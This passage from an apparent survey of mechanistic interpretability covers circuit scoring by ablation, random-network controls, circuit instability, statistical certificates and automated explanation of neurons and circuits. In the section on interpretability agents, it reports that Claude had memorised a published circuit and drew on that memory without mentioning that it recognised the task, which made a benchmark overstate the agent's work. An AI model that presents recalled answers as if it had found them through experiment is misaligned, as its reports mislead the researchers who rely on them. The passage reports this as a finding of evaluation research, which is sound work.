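Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of 81 downstream directions (neurons and other small parts that the core can influence) follow the law. They counted a direction as following the law if its gain was reliably different from zero, which doesn't test whether its response is linear. Fifty-two of the 68 had a negative gain and opposed the core's signal, while the other 16 reinforced it. The researchers chose the 81 because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so these proportions may not hold for other components.

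Straight lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, at two intermediate doses left out of the fit. Interpolating between the neighbouring measurements predicted the same points more accurately, so the true response is slightly curved, and it levels off beyond a dose of −1. These results count against a sudden switch in most of the components tested, but they don't establish an exact law.

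The researchers repeated the experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads that the core can reach had a reliable gain and a nearly straight response, and all seven gains were negative. The strongest by far was −0.89, for a head that Wang and colleagues had already described as working against the right name. The five backup name movers among the seven had gains between −0.13 and −0.02. Of the three remaining heads, two barely responded, and one had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled the strongest opposing head.

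A component can have a negative gain without opposing the answer in the intact model. For example, a head that contributes 0.1 normally and 0.3 after a full swap has a negative gain, but it could reasonably be called a "backup". The dose experiments show that such a head responds gradually, in proportion to the lost signal, so the choice between "opposition" and "backup" is partly a matter of wording. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that other components may be unaffected by the core until an ablation activates them.

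Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller role for normalisation than Rushing and Nanda did. For one strongly responding neuron in each of three models, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, and in half the cases it would have changed the contribution in the wrong direction. But the interventions differ. Deleting a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value for its value on a similar statement need not. Ahmad and colleagues write that experiments that delete a component still need to control for normalisation. Their results also come from one true-or-false task and IOI, each with a single-token answer, so they don't show that the repair seen on general text works the same way.

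### Scoring a circuit by what its removal destroys

Compensation also affects how researchers judge circuits, because a network may not need a circuit that passes a faithfulness test. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, therefore also score a circuit by patching the circuit itself and leaving the rest of the network free to respond. They call this score "kill":

kill = (intact model − model with the circuit patched) / (intact model − model with all candidate components patched)

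Suppose the average logit difference is 4 in the intact model, 1 after patching the circuit and −2 after patching every attention head. The kill score is then (4 − 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. A alone has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill score of 0 in the larger-value network, and a faithfulness of 0 and a kill score of 1 in the smaller-value network.

A circuit can also get a high kill score by including heads that the model needs for every task. The "net" score therefore subtracts from the kill score the average damage that patching the circuit does to other tasks. If patching a circuit destroys 90% of the performance on its own task and an average of 60% on the others, its net score is 0.3.

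Vaidyanathan and colleagues used these scores to compare methods on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their method, JuntaLearner, patches sets of heads together and learns which sets do the most damage when patched. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them. MAttr, a competing method, learns which components to keep while it patches everything else. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and task. Each score covers a range of circuit sizes and gives extra weight to small ones.

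| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

MAttr scores almost as well as the best methods on faithfulness, and clearly better than attribution patching. It scores slightly worse than attribution patching on kill and much worse on net. MAttr was more faithful than JuntaLearner in 8 of the 15 cases, but had a lower kill score in 12 and a lower net score in 13. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to MAttr being trained on the operation that faithfulness measures and JuntaLearner on the one that kill measures.

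The net score revealed another weakness in a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps. In Qwen3-1.7B, its kill scores matched those of the strongest methods on four of the five tasks, but its net scores were negative on three. The method had selected many of the same heads for different tasks, so removing its circuits did more damage elsewhere than to the target task.

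JuntaLearner's average lead over patching one head at a time is only 0.01 on kill and net, and the researchers chose its settings using results on the same tasks. How they ranked the individually patched heads made a larger difference. For the table, they ranked heads by how much each one helps the right answer. Ranking them by the size of their effect in either direction, which also favours heads that work against the right answer, lowered the kill score from 0.64 to 0.56. On the largest model, JuntaLearner was faster, taking at most 16 minutes on the slowest task compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

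Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tried to stop backups from responding by holding some later heads at their original values during a patch. In the bottle example, this is like making Billy's rock miss, so that the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw. For IOI in GPT-2 small, ordinary patching gave the name movers a score of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. Averaged over many choices of which later heads to hold fixed, the scores became 1.16 and 0.60, so the name movers now scored higher, as expected.

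The same technique was less useful for finding circuits. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed during training lowered faithfulness, kill and net in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B it raised net but lowered the other two. Kill scores probably fell because the final test lets backups respond, so a circuit has to include them to do well, but holding them fixed during training makes the method less likely to select them.

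## Random controls and sampling error

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this story as a warning to researchers who study neural networks, who can easily make the same mistake. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none had an average effect on a task and each was tested at the usual 5% level, about seven would still appear to matter.

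According to the paper, correcting for multiple tests isn't enough. An explanation is a statistical estimate, because researchers infer it from a limited number of prompts and interventions. They should report how uncertain it is and test it against a stated alternative, such as the hypothesis that the same method would do equally well on a network with random weights.

### Explanations of random networks

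A network with random weights hasn't learned a task, so any mechanism that a method finds in it is a false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects examples from earlier work. Maps of the pixels that matter most to an image classifier can still look plausible after researchers randomise its weights. Sparse autoencoders find seemingly interpretable features in untrained transformers. Causal methods have the same problem. Exhaustive searches of very small networks found explanations even when the weights were random, and flexible alignment maps gave perfect IIA in untrained language models.

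The paper's experiments only test probes. In one, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older Google language model. The probes clearly beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. Beating guessing is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment.

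The test itself is simple:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real network's score, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 random networks can be enough to get p below 0.05, because p = 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches the real score.

A narrower control keeps the trained word vectors and randomises only the later layers, which separates what those layers add from what the vectors already contain. When the researchers predicted the coordinates of places from their names, the word vectors of Pythia-160M alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing these vectors through layers with random weights lowered the figure to about 38%, while the trained layers did somewhat better.

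*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. Beating it rules out one alternative, but several incompatible explanations of the trained network may still pass the same test.

### How much circuits change with the prompts

To find a circuit, researchers usually average each connection's effect over a set of prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the result depends on the prompts. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the average.

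They then repeated whole searches in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using a form of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps. The table averages the results over models and tasks. Overlap is again the fraction of all the connections in two circuits that appear in both.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's |
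|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same set, with repeats allowed | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits with 100 connections each and an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 connections. Redrawing old prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones, which is surprising because redrawing is a standard way to imitate new data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than its individual connections. That suggestion doesn't fully explain the gap, because new prompts also introduce sampling error. The paraphrase figures cover only two of the three tasks, which makes them harder to compare with the others.

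Changing the search settings had larger effects. In one task, the model has to complete a date with a year later than the one in the prompt. For this task, two settings gave circuits with 10 and 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and the circuits shared only three. On IOI, one circuit shared a single connection with the most typical circuit. However, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on 69 to 82% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about whether a good circuit would be stable.

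Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating a circuit search on at least 100 redrawn sets of prompts and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. A circuit could score lower and still have a stable core, because the measure gives every connection the same weight.

### Variation that more data won't remove

Some of the instability comes from the search method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a flaw in how the method used by Méloux and colleagues averages gradients. The method moves the input in small steps from corrupted to clean, then multiplies the total change in a connection's activation by the average gradient. Suppose the activation stays constant during the first half of the steps, where the gradient is 1, and rises by 4 during the second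 half, where the gradient is 3. The average gradient is 2, so the method gives 4 × 2 = 8. But the activation changed only while the gradient was 3, so its contribution was 4 × 3 = 12.

The newer method multiplies each gradient by the change during that step. Over repeated samples, its circuits overlapped at least as much as those from the older method.

A better estimate doesn't help when the model processes different prompts differently. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from a task in which GPT-2 small chooses a singular or plural verb, and found a separate circuit for each sentence. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. In one case, they tried to use a circuit found on one sentence to make plural verbs more likely in another, but singular verbs became more likely instead.

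Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in countless ways. They give strong evidence that a search on one template may not generalise to others, but weaker evidence that the mechanisms differ, since they compared the circuits' connections and not what the circuits compute. Circuits with different connections turned out to be largely interchangeable in the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied.

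### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict tests to six circuits. Two came from networks compiled from known programs. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models, one each for IOI, completing a date with a later year, continuing repeated text (induction), and predicting variable names in the documentation of Python code (docstring).

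| Test | What the test requires | Compiled circuits that passed | Discovered circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often | Both | None |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Both | Induction |
| Minimality | No connection matters as little as those on a random path added to the circuit | Both | Induction and docstring |

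The equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is always 0.01 below the model's would fail, while one that is 3 above on half the prompts and 3 below on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the researchers didn't detect a problem, and they didn't measure how often these two tests miss one.

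Shi and colleagues also compared each discovered circuit with 100 random circuits, which they built by adding random paths from input to output. The IOI and date circuits matched the full model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But these two circuits failed all three strict tests. The researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the date circuit's without making either circuit less faithful.

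Ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating random connections outside it. But for the IOI and date circuits, resample-ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against judging a circuit only by the damage that removing it causes.

### Disturbances of equal size

A random circuit with the same number of connections controls for the circuit's size, but not for how strongly the ablation disturbs the network. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) controlled for both, testing MambaVision on 50,000 images. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence step by step.

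Mean-ablating a block replaces its output with its average, which changes each number in the output. For the control, Kousar and Zia added the same changes in shuffled order. If the ablation changes three numbers by 3, −1 and 0, the control might change them by 0, 3 and −1. The control's changes have the same overall size and enter the network at the same place, but they no longer set the output to its average.

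The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for the block whose removal did the most damage and for all six attention blocks together. The control figures are averages over ten shuffles.

| Intervention | Most damaging block | All six attention blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 1.13 | 20.58 |
| Same changes, shuffled | 1.29 | 7.81 |

The shuffled changes did at least as much damage as ablating this block, which a researcher would judge the most important in the model from the ablation alone. Kousar and Zia conclude that the block ranks first because the network is especially sensitive to disturbances at that point, not because of what the block computes. Flipping the signs of randomly chosen changes instead of shuffling them gave a similar loss of 1.35 points.

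The difference between ablation and control, averaged over all 12 blocks of the smallest MambaVision model, was close to zero, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, an attention-only image model, ablating some blocks did up to 4.2 points more damage than the control, so the method can detect a difference. But ablating a single block in MambaVision does little damage, so a large difference was unlikely. Relative to that damage, the effect of a block's content was about as large in MambaVision as in Swin-T, another attention-only model.

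The control leaves the block's original output in place and adds interference of the same size, which can also prevent later layers from using the block's information. It therefore doesn't show that this information is useless. Removing all six attention blocks together did far more damage than the matched control, which suggests that their content does matter. That control used the same shuffle for every block in a stage of the network, so the disturbances could add up across blocks as they do in the real ablation.

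A single shuffle can also mislead. In the largest MambaVision model, three blocks seemed to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points after one shuffle, but the estimates fell to between 0.00 and 0.09 after ten.

### Intervals that remain valid when testing stops early

Even with a good control, researchers need to know how far a measured average might be from the true one. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, first requires them to specify the population of inputs and interventions that the score averages over. For the IOI task, this population might consist of all pairs of clean and corrupted sentences from a certain generator, with the same 13 heads restored each time.

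An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the researcher chose the number of tests in advance. If the researcher instead checks the result after every 100 prompts and stops when it looks good, each check is another chance to be misled by sampling error. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that have a 95% chance of containing the true average at every sample size at once, so the researcher can stop at any time without invalidating them.

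A simple version divides the permitted 5% error among all possible sample sizes:

error allowed at n tests = 0.05 × 6 / (π²n²)

These shares add up to 0.05 over all values of n. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval extends this far on either side of the measured average:

half-width = √(ln(2 / error allowed) / (2n))

Asiaee restored 13 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small on 2,000 sentence pairs, and they recovered 0.972 of the logit difference on average. The error probability allowed at n = 2,000 is about 7.6 × 10⁻⁹, which gives a half-width of √(19.4 / 4,000) = 0.070, so the true average is at least 0.902. A researcher who had fixed the sample at 2,000 and checked only once would get a half-width of 0.030.

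That formula allows for widely scattered scores, but the actual scores varied little. A second method takes advantage of this. In it, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the true average. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the method rules out every value against which the gambler does so. The second method reduced the half-width to about 0.005 and raised the lower limit to 0.966. It needed 357 sentence pairs to establish that the average is at least 0.95, which the simple method couldn't do with 2,000.

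Researchers can also concentrate on interventions they expect to fail, as long as they correct for this when averaging. If they test one kind of intervention twice as often as it occurs in the population, they should give each of its results half the weight.

### What a certificate leaves out

The interval applies only to the chosen score and population. In the IOI experiment, Asiaee counted any recovery above 1 as 1, so a circuit that greatly exaggerates the model's preference for the right name would get a perfect score. The certificate also covers only sentences like those tested, and the model may use other connections for a different template.

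Another of Asiaee's experiments shows how much the choice of interventions matters. The original network recognised handwritten digits and had 512 units in its second hidden layer, and simplified versions kept 256 of them. Asiaee measured how often each version's predictions agreed with the original's after interchange interventions, which replaced some units' values with those from another image.

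| Units removed | Agreement when each kept unit had a 10% chance of being swapped | Agreement when the chance was 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Those that varied least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| A random half | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With a 10% chance of swapping, both versions received a certificate of at least 90% agreement, including the one that had lost a random half of its units. With a 50% chance, neither did. The 10% certificates are valid, but a high score under such mild interventions is weak evidence that the chosen units are the right ones. Asiaee notes that the method can't determine whether an explanation captures the causal structure of interest. A researcher who tests many circuits and reports the best also needs to correct the intervals for the number tested.

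### Better than every random circuit, but often wrong

A hypothetical IOI experiment shows how a circuit can pass a random control and still be a poor explanation. The full model gives the right name on all 1,000 test sentences. A researcher ablates everything outside a proposed circuit and counts how often the ablated model gives the same answer as the full model. The researcher also tests 100 random circuits of the same size.

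| Sentences | Number | Proposed circuit matches the model | Best random circuit matches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name comes first | 600 | 590 | 330 |
| Right name comes second | 400 | 110 | 230 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 560 (56%) |

None of the 100 random circuits does as well overall as the proposed one, so p = 1/101, or about 0.01, and the result is very unlikely to be luck. But the circuit gives a different answer from the model on 300 sentences. With a sample size fixed in advance, the simple 95% interval for its rate of agreement is about 66% to 74%, so testing more sentences of the same kind wouldn't bring the rate close to 100%.

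Wu and colleagues found that many extreme faithfulness scores came from dividing by a near-zero effect in the full model. That can't explain these errors, because the researcher only counted answers.

The breakdown suggests that the circuit mostly outputs whichever name comes first. This rule is right for 60% of the sentences, so it beats random circuits that do little better than guessing. The circuit matches the model 98% of the time on sentences in which the right name comes first, but narrowing the claim to those sentences still wouldn't show that the circuit detects the repeated name. Position alone is enough to get them right, as in the split task that Chen and colleagues used.

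## Written explanations scored by intervention

To test a written explanation such as "this neuron stands for years", a researcher first has to decide what should happen if it is true. The explanation doesn't specify which parts of a network to ablate, as a circuit does, or predict the output after a swap, as an algorithm does. The table shows three ways to make that decision.

| Test | What the description "years" predicts | Why a true description might still fail |
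|---|---|---|
| Activation | The neuron is active on "1959" and "2003" but not on "pizza" | The researcher and the description may mean different things by "years" |
| Swap | On "The year after 2023 is", giving the neuron its value from "The year after college is" stops the model from answering 2024 | Other neurons may also carry the year |
| Amplification | Forcing the neuron to a high value makes the model write about years | The neuron may have this effect only in some contexts |

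The activation test involves no intervention, so a neuron can pass it even if nothing later in the network uses its output. The other two tests are causal, but they test different claims. A swap tests whether the neuron carries the year in one task, while amplification tests what it promotes in general.

### Descriptions of single neurons

Most automatic methods generate descriptions from activations. In the best-known effort, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), they ran 60,000 short excerpts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the five on which a neuron was most active. To score a description, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activations on ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted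 and actual activations.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each description, they collected sentences containing a word or phrase that fits it, and sentences containing a word or phrase that activates the neuron.

precision = (cases that fit and activate the neuron) / (cases that fit) = 0.64

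recall = (cases that fit and activate the neuron) / (cases that activate the neuron) = 0.50

Even the highest-scoring descriptions missed half of the real activations, and about a third of the activations they predicted didn't happen. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one test sentence.

The original score can miss such errors because it uses so few excerpts. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as standing for the years 2000 and 2001, but the neuron is active only on "2000". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is only 0.5%, so the description will almost certainly get a perfect score. If half of the test sentences contain "2000" and the other half contain "2001", the description's precision is 50%.

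For the swap test, Huang and colleagues ran interchange interventions on tasks that the model always gets right and that depend on the concept in a neuron's description. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the described concepts.

This counts against the claim that one neuron determines the concept in a task, but the neuron might still contribute to it. Another of their results suggests the information is spread across many neurons. When they trained a probe to detect each concept from 16 neurons, randomly chosen neurons did almost as well as neurons with similar descriptions (0.69 against 0.73 on a measure that combines precision and recall). With so many other neurons carrying the same information, replacing one neuron's value might have little effect even if the model uses that neuron.

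### What activates a feature and what it promotes

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) scored the same descriptions both ways, for neurons and SAE features in four language models. In the input test, another language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average.

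In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". They do the same for two randomly chosen features, at strengths that change the model's predictions by similar amounts. A judge model then reads the feature's description and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

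The comparison covered three ways of writing feature descriptions. The usual method starts from the texts that activate a feature most. The second uses the words that the feature's direction would promote if the model converted it directly into logits. The third amplifies the feature and records which words gain or lose the most.

Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test than descriptions from the two output-based methods, so the ranking of the three methods depends on the test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, descriptions based on activating texts passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 74% for the output-based methods. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B, they passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% and 55%.

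The output scores are low for every method. If each description either clearly matches the texts or is so unclear that the judge has to guess, a pass rate of 49% means that only about 24% of descriptions clearly match, and a pass rate of 57% means that about 35% do. Both tests are also lenient. A description passes the input test even if the difference in activation is tiny, and a vague description can pass the output test if the other two features happen to promote something unrelated.

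Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests. One feature was active on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it made the model write about war. Either observation alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used descriptions based on outputs to find texts that activated some supposedly "dead" features, for which nobody had found an activating input.

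Activation tests can also disagree with each other. Suppose a feature is active on every mention of a dog. The description "poodles" does well when used to write new sentences that activate the feature, but badly when used to recognise known activating sentences, because it misses the other breeds. The description "animals" has the opposite problem. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of activation test and a steering test to compare ordinary descriptions with a restricted notation that resembles a search pattern. The paper lists significant advantages for the notation only on activation tests, and these are not evidence that it describes a feature's effects better.

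### AI agents that explain circuits

Researchers have also begun to use AI agents to explain whole circuits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one using Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic language model. The agent receives 20 prompts and a list of the components in a known circuit. For each component, it proposes hypotheses, designs prompts, runs patching and other experiments, and writes a description. Claude then groups components that seem to have the same role.

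The researchers tested the agent on six published circuits, with OpenAI's GPT-5 judging whether its descriptions matched the human ones. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote each description in a single step, without running any experiments itself. A score based on the final description doesn't measure whether the agent designed better experiments.

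The human answers were also less reliable than an answer key should be. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label was meant for IOI sentences and may still be right there, but it doesn't describe the head's behaviour in general. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the key.

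Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without running any experiments, it listed individual heads and their roles. The memorisation was easy to miss in the agent's work, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled versions of them:

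result shown to the agent = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent's accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7. α would make no difference if the agent only recited what it remembered, so it must have been using the results. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, which is harder to interpret because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or recognised the real pattern through the noise.

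### Exchanging heads that should have the same role

Haklay and colleagues propose another test that doesn't need a human answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers exchange the weights that determine where the heads attend, then separately those that determine what they copy. The average change in the output from the two exchanges is the distance between the heads. Each head then gets a score for how well it fits the group that the agent put it in:

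score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A negative score means the head is more like the heads in another group than those in its own.

For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, random groups scored −0.28 on average, the agent's groups 0.03 and the human groups 0.21. Over five tasks, the agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, so its groups were usually better than random but not very coherent. In four of the five tasks, higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree more with the published groupings.

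This test scores only the grouping, so an agent that grouped all the name movers together but called them "verb detectors" would get the same score as one that described them correctly. The measure may also be flawed, since the human grouping for one task scored only 0.02. Two heads could do the same job but read their inputs from different directions in activation space, and exchanging their weights would then make them look unrelated.

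### Hypotheses that agents fail to test

Testing on networks built from known programs avoids incomplete answer keys and most of the risk of memorisation. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of the InterpBench networks, whose programs specify the roles of 163 components. Their agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times.

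In the X-Proportion network, for example, the agent noticed that the first MLP's output had a different size on "x" than on other letters, and proposed that the MLP detects "x". It planned to swap the MLP's activations between "x" and other letters and check whether the network then counted "x" as another letter and other letters as "x". This is a good test because the hypothesis predicts a specific new output.

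An agent studying a network that flags spam words proposed that an MLP combines information from earlier words. The agent planned to patch the MLP and ablate one of its neurons, and expected performance to drop. Performance could drop for many other reasons, so this plan didn't test whether earlier words matter.

The table compares four language models as the agent. Human raters scored the test plans for 17 components, while the other columns cover the whole benchmark.

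| Model | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | Code that ran without errors | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Tasks identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.71 | 62% | 0.25 | 25% |

Proposing hypotheses was the easier step. On the same 17 components, the first three models averaged 1.94 out of 2 for whether their hypotheses followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but often couldn't run them, while Claude planned weaker tests but could run them. Better tools wouldn't fix a plan that tests the wrong thing, but many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, which Khan and colleagues think such tools could reduce.

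Without the testing step, every model identified a smaller share of the tasks. Gemini fell from 83% to 69%, and GPT-5.4 from 63% to 60%. But an agent can also get the right answer without testing anything. On 31 of the networks, the researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the same information without the fixed steps. It identified as many tasks as their own agent when both used the same Claude model, but it performed a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

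A smaller test used a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Some of the circuit's ten components carry signals that correlate with the answer but have little causal effect. Claude described eight components correctly. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got only one right because it often mistook such signals for causes. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but a successful intervention test should have caught this mistake.

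Readers can't easily detect missing or broken tests from a written report. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks interpretability research by rerunning its code, and used it on 30 projects by humans and AI agents. The agent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checks, but on only about 45% when it couldn't run the code or could read only the report. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Some failures were minor, such as a missing software package, but in one project a central measurement came out as 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66.

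### Training a model to predict patches

Instead of building an agent, researchers can train a model to describe its own computation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of ordinary interpretability experiments as training data. In the patching experiments, they used pairs of prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". They patched the activation at one word, averaged over a block of layers, from the second prompt into the first, and recorded whether the answer changed and what it changed to.

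Next, they trained a copy of the model to predict this result in words. The copy receives the prompt, the location of the patch and the patched-in activation, which the researchers insert into its input as if it were a word. It might then answer that the output changes to "Italy". The original model stays fixed, so strictly speaking the copy is explaining the model as it was before this training.

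The table shows how well three models predicted patches in Qwen3-8B.

| Model making the prediction | Whole prediction right | Whether the answer changes | What the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 |

The scores are out of 100, and the middle column gives equal weight to cases with and without a change. The untrained model is a weak baseline. The researchers chose their examples so that the answer changes in half of them, at every position and in every block of layers. If the test examples have the same balance, a model that always predicted "no change" and gave Qwen's normal answer would get about half of the whole predictions right. But it would score only 33 in the middle column, so the trained model's 80.2 shows that it learned to distinguish many of the cases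 where the answer changes from those where it doesn't.

Li and colleagues argue that a model has privileged access to its own internals, because Qwen predicts the effects of patching Qwen better than Llama does. In their experiments on feature descriptions, however, models explained Llama-3.1-8B better when their activations resembled its own, and the older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the ability to read the inserted vector, which needn't involve privileged access.

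### A prediction that beats its own answer key

The feature descriptions also show that the rating of a written explanation can depend on how it is scored. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own SAE features, using labels from a public database as the right answers. The trained model's descriptions scored 45.1 on how well another model could predict the feature's activations from them, and the database labels scored 43.3. The descriptions scored 76 out of 100 on similarity to the database labels, as judged by a language model.

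The similarity score treats every reference label as correct, so it penalises a description that improves on a bad label. The activation score doesn't have this problem. Li and colleagues attribute the result to errors in the labels, and a model trained on thousands of labels may well learn the general pattern without copying every mistake. However, the advantage is less than two points, and neither score involves an intervention, so a description could do well on both and still be wrong about how the feature affects the output.

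Although the patching task involves an intervention, predicting the result of one patch is not the same as explaining the network. The trained model receives the patched-in activation. If that activation clearly contains "Rome" or "Italy", the model can reasonably guess "changes to Italy" by reading information from the activation, as a probe does. To predict that the answer won't change, the model also needs some sense of when later layers don't use that information, but it could have learned this from thousands of examples without representing the steps the network takes from Rome to Italy.

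An explanation of those steps should also predict the results of other interventions, such as ablating the attention head that moves the information or patching two places at once. Li and colleagues trained models separately for each type of question, so their results don't show whether learning about patches helps a model answer other types. Even a perfect predictor would only reproduce what patching measures, including misleading results caused by unnatural states or backup components.

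Accurate predictions would still be useful. They could help researchers choose which experiments to run, and a complete set would contain much of the evidence needed to work out the mechanism. At 64% accuracy, however, researchers need to check each important prediction against an actual patch. The paper recommends such checks where the stakes are high.

The same approach worked better for changes to the input. The researchers added hints such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change without the hint. It got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama and 8.9% for the untrained Qwen, which hardly ever predicted a change. This task involves no activation, so Qwen's advantage can't come from reading one. It may come from Qwen predicting its own answer to the question, which doesn't require explaining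 how the hint had its effect.

### Concepts shared by reasoning and answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team that found the IOI circuit) tested whether this reasoning involves the same internal concepts as answering directly. They ran five models on four sets of questions, with and without written reasoning, and kept the questions on which both runs gave the same answer. They recorded which SAE features were active in each run at the point where the model answers.

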